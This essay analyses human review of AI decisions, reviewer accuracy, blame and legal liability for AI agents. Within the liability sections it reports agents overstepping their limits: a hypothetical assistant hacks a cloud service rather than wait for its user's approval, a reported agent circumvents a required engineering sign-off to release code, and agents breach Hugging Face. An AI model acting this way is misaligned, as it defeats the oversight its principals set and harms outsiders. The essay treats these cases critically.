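Software can use a default in place of a missing fact when the action is easy to reverse, but a default cannot satisfy a duty to have a person decide. If a lender's software refuses an applicant because the reviewer did not respond within 24 hours, nobody has taken part in the decision. The case should instead go to a deputy with the same authority, or wait if the deputy is also absent.

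Tallam's architecture "fails closed", meaning an action goes ahead only if every relevant control approves it. This is usually the safe choice, but waiting can also commit the company, as with the maintenance contract that renews automatically. A manager should therefore decide in advance what the agent does if the notice deadline arrives without an answer.

For ordinary errors, a review is worth waiting for only while the delay costs less than the review saves. Handing over the valve batch saved €800 on average. If each day of delay costs €300, the review is no longer worth the wait after about two and a half days, and the agent can act on its own answer unless another check requires a person.

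Small programming choices can stop these rules from working. In the sample code in Roitman's book, a tool marked as requiring approval runs without it if the developer forgets to connect the function that asks for approval. If the function is connected, the code sets no time limit on the wait. According to guidance from Microsoft, handovers also fail when the signal is unclear or late, or when the person doesn't know how to take over.

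An approval can also go out of date. If the manager approves an order at $12,000 and the price has risen to $13,500 by the time the agent resumes, the agent should run the checks again, because nobody has agreed to the new price.

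## Whether human reviewers improve decisions, and who answers for them

A company can send the right cases to a manager and still get worse decisions, because the manager may overrule the software when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how well people work with AI, mostly on tasks with answers that could be scored. The results are therefore more useful for judging whether reviewers correct mistakes than how well they settle ties, which have no right answer.

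### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

The usual baseline is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from more than 100 experiments. They put every result on a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / *s*

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average scores of the two groups, *s* is the standard deviation of individual scores, and *J* is a correction for small samples that is slightly below 1. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means the two averages differ by about five points.

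Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the figures.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

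In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Suppose a claims officer alone is right in 70 of 100 cases, the software alone in 90, and the two together in 82. The officer makes 12 more correct decisions with the software than without it, but the office would get eight more by using the software alone.

The example also explains how two findings that seem to conflict can both be true. When the AI was better than the people, combinations of the two did worse than the AI alone in the 2024 analysis, yet people gained most from AI in the 2026 analysis. The first finding compares the pair with the software, and the second compares it with the officer. In the 2024 analysis, combinations did better than either people or AI alone when the people were better than the AI, probably because someone who knows more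 than the software can tell when to ignore it.

The 2026 averages are a poor guide to any particular office, because about 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Only 171 results included a test of the AI alone. The experiments also covered many ways of working with AI, including some in which people used it to create things and nobody reviewed a decision. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. They included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so the models in them are often weaker than those a company can buy now.

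### How good a reviewer has to be

Whether review helps depends on two habits of the reviewer. Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. After review, the error rate is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is lower than *e* only when:

*c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

For human review to reduce errors when the software is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely.

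Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of errors but makes 5% of right answers wrong. In 1,000 decisions with 100 errors, the reviewer fixes 60 and adds 45, so the total falls to 85. The company then buys better software that makes only 10 errors. The reviewer now fixes six and adds about 50, so the total rises from 10 to about 54. Review now does more harm than good, even though the reviewer is as careful as before.

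Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) is the strongest evidence so far that a reviewer may be much less accurate than the system. The study's AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

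These figures compare the system with physicians but do not test a physician who reviews the system's diagnosis. In 100 of the hard cases, the system misdiagnoses 17. If a reviewing physician corrected five of those errors but changed eight correct diagnoses to wrong ones, 20 patients would be misdiagnosed. If the physician corrected the same five but changed only two correct diagnoses, 14 would be. We cannot tell from the averages which outcome is more likely, because the physicians may have been right about some of the cases the system missed.

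The study has other limits. A simulated patient cannot look frightened or forget to mention a medicine, and a hospital would normally send a very hard case to a specialist. A diagnosis also does not settle what to do next. Whether an 85-year-old should have risky surgery depends partly on what they want from their remaining years, and the study did not score that.

### Where staff corrected a tool

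Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses software to score reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Call workers see the score and decide whether the county should investigate. Lee and colleagues describe two earlier studies of these workers. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that the workers' judgement narrowed the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation, from 20% for the algorithm alone to 9%. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow the software when it displayed an incorrect estimate of risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

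The workers departed from the displayed score more often when it was wrong, which is better evidence that they corrected errors than the smaller racial gap is. They were responding to something in the case that the score had missed. A smaller gap may be fairer, but it does not by itself show that the workers found more of the children who were in danger.

Advisers at Georgia State University also seem to have added information. In a randomised trial of an advising programme that used an algorithm, Schechtman and colleagues estimated that roughly two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly based on information the algorithm did not have. Lee and colleagues studied admissions officers who could read essays and recommendation letters, and found that it made little difference which of two scores the officers saw.

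### Where they did not

Sele and Chugunova tested monitoring in an online experiment with 292 people (*Putting a Human in the Loop*, 2024). Participants made predictions and could take recommendations from an algorithm or from another person. Some had to accept the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it. Being able to adjust recommendations made people more willing to use the algorithm. But they were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate, so the human check made the decisions worse.

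The opposite happened in Allegheny County, possibly because the reviewers there had more information. A call worker can compare a score with the caller's account and the family's records, while a participant in an online prediction task has little information besides the recommendation. A case that misleads the algorithm may well mislead the participant too.

Reviewers with knowledge and authority do not always improve decisions. Albright examined a bail reform in Kentucky that gave judges a recommended default based on risk scores. Judges could depart from the default, and they set harsher conditions than it recommended more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Their discretion widened the racial gap in pretrial detention, whereas the call workers' discretion had narrowed a gap.

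It is harder to say whether judges improved decisions in Virginia. Stevenson and Doleac found that risk scores affected sentences there, but that judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores and used the scores less over time. The tool did not produce the expected gains in public safety. Someone who cares only about predicting crime would count the leniency as an error, while a judge who thinks that youth reduces blame would consider it a proper use of judgment. A court has to decide how much youth should count before it can say whether its judges improve on the software.

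### Why reviewers stop checking

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the software raised no alarm. Both mistakes lower *c*, the share of errors that the reviewer corrects. A reviewer can also trust software too little, which raises *f*, the share of right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. In experiments on "algorithm aversion", people who saw an algorithm make a mistake discounted its advice even when the algorithm was still more accurate than the human alternative.

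Showing reviewers the recommendation before the file encourages automation bias. A loan officer who sees "refuse" first will tend to read the file as an explanation of the refusal, so a gap in the applicant's income looks like confirmation. An officer who reads the file first and writes down a view can then compare it with the recommendation. This takes longer, so a company might ask for it only in cases where a disagreement would matter.

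Approval fatigue comes from repetition. Suppose a purchasing manager approves 100 orders a day and one in 200 is wrong. Checking each order for six minutes would take ten hours a day, and the manager would find one bad order every two days. Skimming each order for 30 seconds takes 50 minutes, and nothing bad follows for 199 orders out of 200, so careful checking seems unnecessary. As the software improves, the manager also gets less practice at spotting bad orders.

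A high approval rate does not prove that this has happened, because a careful manager who receives mostly sound orders also approves nearly all of them. A company can learn more by adding faulty orders to the queue, as airports add images of weapons to baggage scans. If the manager stops 12 of 20 planted errors, the company has an estimate of *c*, and the manager has seen errors often enough to remember what they look like.

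Even diligent reviewers sometimes cannot keep up with an automated system. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Chris Painter, the president of the AI evaluation group METR, said that the speed and volume of AI agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible. He also said that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Such monitoring can help find known kinds of mistake, but no person makes the decision that a contract or a tie between options may require.

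A score can also change a reviewer's priorities. In laboratory experiments, Green and Chen found that risk scores changed how much weight people gave to risk relative to other considerations, even when people's predictions became more accurate. An official who sees a large red number for fraud risk may give less thought to a claimant's hardship. When a decision depends on priorities, a company should therefore think carefully about which figures it puts at the top of the screen.

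### When review has helped

Across these studies, review worked better under some conditions than others:

- The reviewer had relevant information that the software lacked, as the Allegheny call workers and the Georgia State advisers did.
- The reviewer was better at the task than the software was on its own.
- People and AI handled different parts of the work. In the 2026 meta-analysis, this went with better results both against people alone and against the better of the two.
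- The AI explained its output. This went with larger gains over people alone.
- The reviewer could overrule the software in practice. The Allegheny workers did so even when they needed a supervisor's permission.

The third and fourth conditions come from comparisons between different experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that they cannot isolate the cause, because researchers who divided up the work may also have chosen tasks that suited that division. In the same data, paid online workers gained less from AI than other participants, so an office's own staff may not behave like people recruited online.

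Kentucky's judges met the last condition, and probably the first, so an organisation also needs to check in which direction its reviewers override the software. A monthly table of overrides by race, sex and age would take an analyst an afternoon and might have revealed the pattern in Kentucky years earlier.

### Green's objection and a reply

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies, many of which require a person to oversee an algorithm or give that person the final say. Green argues that the evidence does not show people can do what these policies require. People struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is, and they override it in ways that can make decisions less accurate or less fair.

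If human oversight doesn't work, a policy that relies on it does more harm than leaving a gap. An agency that wants to use a flawed tool can reassure the public by pointing to the official who reviews the tool's output, even though that safeguard fails. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that any proposed oversight works. The plan would then go through democratic review before anyone deploys the tool.

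Crootof, Kaminski and Price share much of this scepticism. They warn that pairing a person with a machine can combine the weaknesses of both just as easily as the strengths. But they think the usual failure is that lawmakers add a person without deciding what the person is for. Someone added to correct errors needs training and better information than the machine has. Someone added to slow a process needs the power to pause it, and someone added to treat applicants with dignity needs time to listen. They point to railways, nuclear plants and medical devices, where regulators have long treated the operator and the machine as one system and set requirements for training, design and working conditions.

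The two positions partly agree, because under either one an agency could not just write "a human will review all decisions." Green is more convincing about error correction. An agency can test reviewers on past cases before launch, and if they add more errors than they remove, it has no good reason to rely on them. His argument is weaker when the person is there for something other than accuracy. A purchasing manager who breaks a tie between two suppliers has no mistake to catch, so an experiment on prediction cannot show that the manager is useless.

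Green's worry about legitimacy survives the reply, however, because token review is still much cheaper than a properly supported role.

### Blame without control

A reviewer who can't improve decisions can still be blamed for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the person nearest the controls may take the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

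One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control within minutes. They made serious errors, but they had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude because automation normally flew the plane, and they had to take over when doing so was hardest. Blaming only the pilots leaves out whoever decided that they would need so little practice.

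The lender's employee who reviews 300 cases a day is in a similar position. If the model wrongly refuses 20 applicants and the employee signs all 20 refusals, the lender can discipline the employee and keep using the model. A fair inquiry would examine what the employee could have seen in 96 seconds on each case and who set the quota.

Philosophers usually worry about the reverse problem, in which nobody is to blame. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) traces the term "responsibility gap" to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. Manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but Matthias argued that they lack control over a learning machine whose behaviour they cannot predict. Krook adds the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible.

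A crumple zone can fill such a gap. If the model developer, the vendor and the head of lending each contributed a little to the 20 refusals, the reviewer's signature is the easiest contribution to find. Giving every decision a named approver therefore guarantees that someone will be blamed, though not necessarily fairly.

### Who answers for an agent

Courts mostly treat the purchasing agent's orders as the manufacturer's own. It is less clear who should pay when an agent injures an outsider by doing something nobody asked for. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) reports discussions of an imaginary case among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community.

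Alice asks her AI assistant to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. She has told it to check with her before any high-impact action. The assistant needs her details, but the cloud service that stores them is down for maintenance. The assistant hacks into the service, causing further disruption and exposing other customers' data, which thieves then use. According to its written reasoning, it would normally have asked Alice, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

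If the victims sue for negligence, they have to show that someone owed them a duty of care and fell short of it, that this caused their loss, and that the loss was not too remote. Each step is difficult:

- **Duty:** the company that sold Alice the assistant has no relationship with strangers whose data sat on another firm's servers.
- **Breach:** the model developer may have trained and tested the model properly, and Alice gave a sensible instruction.
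- **Causation:** the hack might have come from the model's training, the assistant's design or the wording of Alice's request, and the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the action.
- **Remoteness:** the law asks whether the *type* of harm was foreseeable, not the exact manner. Financial loss from a trading agent is foreseeable even if the way it happens is bizarre, but a cyberattack by a booking assistant may be a different type of harm altogether.

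Everyone may therefore have taken reasonable care, in which case the victims bear the loss. Some members of the group replied that people already know agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds or uses one accepts that risk. Most thought existing law could deal with many cases, though ordinary claimants would struggle to prove what went wrong.

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove fault. One defined company would compensate them first, then recover money from others in the chain. The group's main concerns were that companies might face losses with no clear limit, and that a firm that tested its agent thoroughly would owe as much as one that did not. Possible compromises include capping the amount, limiting the rule to high-risk uses, or making the company prove that it was careful. The EU has gone further for defective products, and according to IMDA, its revised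 Product Liability Directive will cover damage from defects in AI systems that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

Alice's case also shows why telling an agent to ask for approval is a weak safeguard. The group heard of a real agent that had fixed a software bug and needed the head of engineering to authorise the release. The engineer was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval step and released the fix. Neither Alice nor the engineer decided anything. Holding them responsible for poor supervision would make them crumple zones. The better remedy is to deny the agent the access it needs to proceed without them.

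The group accepted that meaningful human review becomes harder to sustain as agents work faster, and discussed reserving human authorisation for significant decisions. In the Business Times article *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, the technology chief of Singapore's GovTech agency observes that checking every decision gets harder just when companies need it most. On this view, a company should expect to be asked afterwards whether it acted as a sensible business would have. Its answer would include records of how much time its reviewers had.

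### The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act

In the United States, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The proposal follows a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code.

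Under the bill described in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable for failing to build in reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop such operators and developers.

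This would address a weakness in current law. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that computer crime laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is difficult to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. Under the developer's part of the bill, liability would depend instead on safeguards, which a company controls. The operator's part looks harder to apply because, if the *agent* has to be reckless, courts will have to decide what recklessness means in software that has no legal state of mind.

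The bill covers only hacking, so it would not help someone whose loan application an agent wrongly refused, or a manufacturer whose agent signed a bad contract. Its prospects are uncertain, since President Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation of AI. Meanwhile, plaintiffs are relying on existing law. Dickinson Wright describes two suits against OpenAI over its agents' behaviour, one by a nonprofit and one by Florida's attorney general, who also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally.

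### Contracts that move the loss to the customer

Most companies rent their agents, and the contract usually determines whether the vendor or the customer bears a loss. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) warns that many of these contracts leave the customer with the risk of what the agent does. Vendors typically supply the software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy. Reworked, a trade publication, reports that every major enterprise provider also excludes consequential losses, and that these providers typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees.

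Suppose the manufacturer pays $2,000 a month for its purchasing agent, and a mistake by the agent stops production and costs $200,000. The cap limits any claim to $24,000, or 12% of the loss. Because lost production may count as a consequential loss, the vendor might owe nothing.

Meta's new commercial terms, which took effect on 30 October 2026, go further by making business customers "solely responsible" for the risks of its AI features. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* explains that businesses using Meta's customer service agents must also indemnify Meta, covering claims against it and its legal fees. If such an agent misstated a refund policy, as Air Canada's chatbot did with its bereavement policy, the business could owe money to both the customer and Meta, even though Meta built the model and knows far more about how it behaves.

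Consumers face similar terms. Anthropic makes users of its consumer products responsible for all actions its models take for them. Wells Fargo's online terms, in force since 24 November, treat every transaction a customer's AI agent starts as authorised by the customer, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. However, banks' warnings that customers could be liable for AI mistakes do not automatically override federal consumer protection law, which may cover some unauthorised electronic transactions, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

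Vendors have also begun to write human review into their terms. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) describes Anthropic's usage policy, which since 12 November has required human oversight of decisions with a high impact on people's rights and wellbeing. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* adds that in fields such as health, law and finance, the person must have the authority to review and change the model's recommendations. Requiring this authority is better than requiring only a signature, and it could help a compliance officer argue for more staff.

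The same kind of clause can also work against the customer and its employees. According to PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk*, the software company Splunk appears to make its customers responsible for reviewing and approving AI actions, and to require them to indemnify it if they fail to apply the required oversight. If an employee approves a faulty action after a ten-second look, the vendor can blame the customer's review and the customer can blame the employee, so the loss falls on the person who had the least influence over the design.

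A customer with bargaining power should ask for a higher cap on losses caused by the agent exceeding its instructions, and for access to the logs it would need to prove the cause. A small business that has to accept standard terms can at least limit what the agent may do. A contract can determine which company finally pays a civil claim, but it does not bind an outsider such as the cloud provider in Alice's case, and a vendor cannot use it to pass on a criminal conviction.

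### Whether answerability is reason enough

Even if an organisation has good evidence that its reviewers make decisions less accurate, it might want a person to decide because somebody should answer for the result. Answering for a decision means explaining it, accepting criticism or punishment if it was wrong, and having the power to do something different next time.

Being accountable for automated decisions does not normally require a person to decide each case. The director of a hospital laboratory is accountable for an analyser that processes thousands of blood samples a day. The director chose the machine, tests it against known samples, and must act if its results drift. If someone had to approve every reading by eye, another person would sign each form, but more readings would be wrong.

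Victims of a bad decision can be compensated without a person having taken part in it either, through strict liability or insurance. If compensation is the aim, lawmakers should directly choose who pays, because an employee who signs refusals is unlikely to have the money.

People may still want a person to hear them before a decision that could change their lives, even if the outcome is the same. This is reasonable, and a legislature may decide it is worth some loss of accuracy. But the people who bear that loss should know its size. In the diagnosis example, a physician who corrected five errors in every 100 cases and introduced eight would leave three more patients with the wrong diagnosis. Few patients would accept that extra risk so that a physician could sign off on the diagnosis. They would do better if the system made the diagnosis and a physician explained it, listened to objections,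 and helped them choose a treatment.

The case for a human decision is stronger when accuracy can't settle the matter. If neither valve supplier is better, having a manager choose between them doesn't reduce accuracy and takes only the manager's time. The same is true of accepting a five-year exclusivity clause, or using a shipping route whose risk nobody can assess. Software may still be better than the manager at checking the figures, and it should do that part. But someone has to commit the company to a priority or a risk, and a person who was free to refuse can later explain why they agreed.

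This justification fails if the manager cannot refuse in practice. A manager who has ten seconds to decide and has been warned about delays adds neither accuracy nor an explanation. If the choice then goes badly, whoever designed the job should answer for it.
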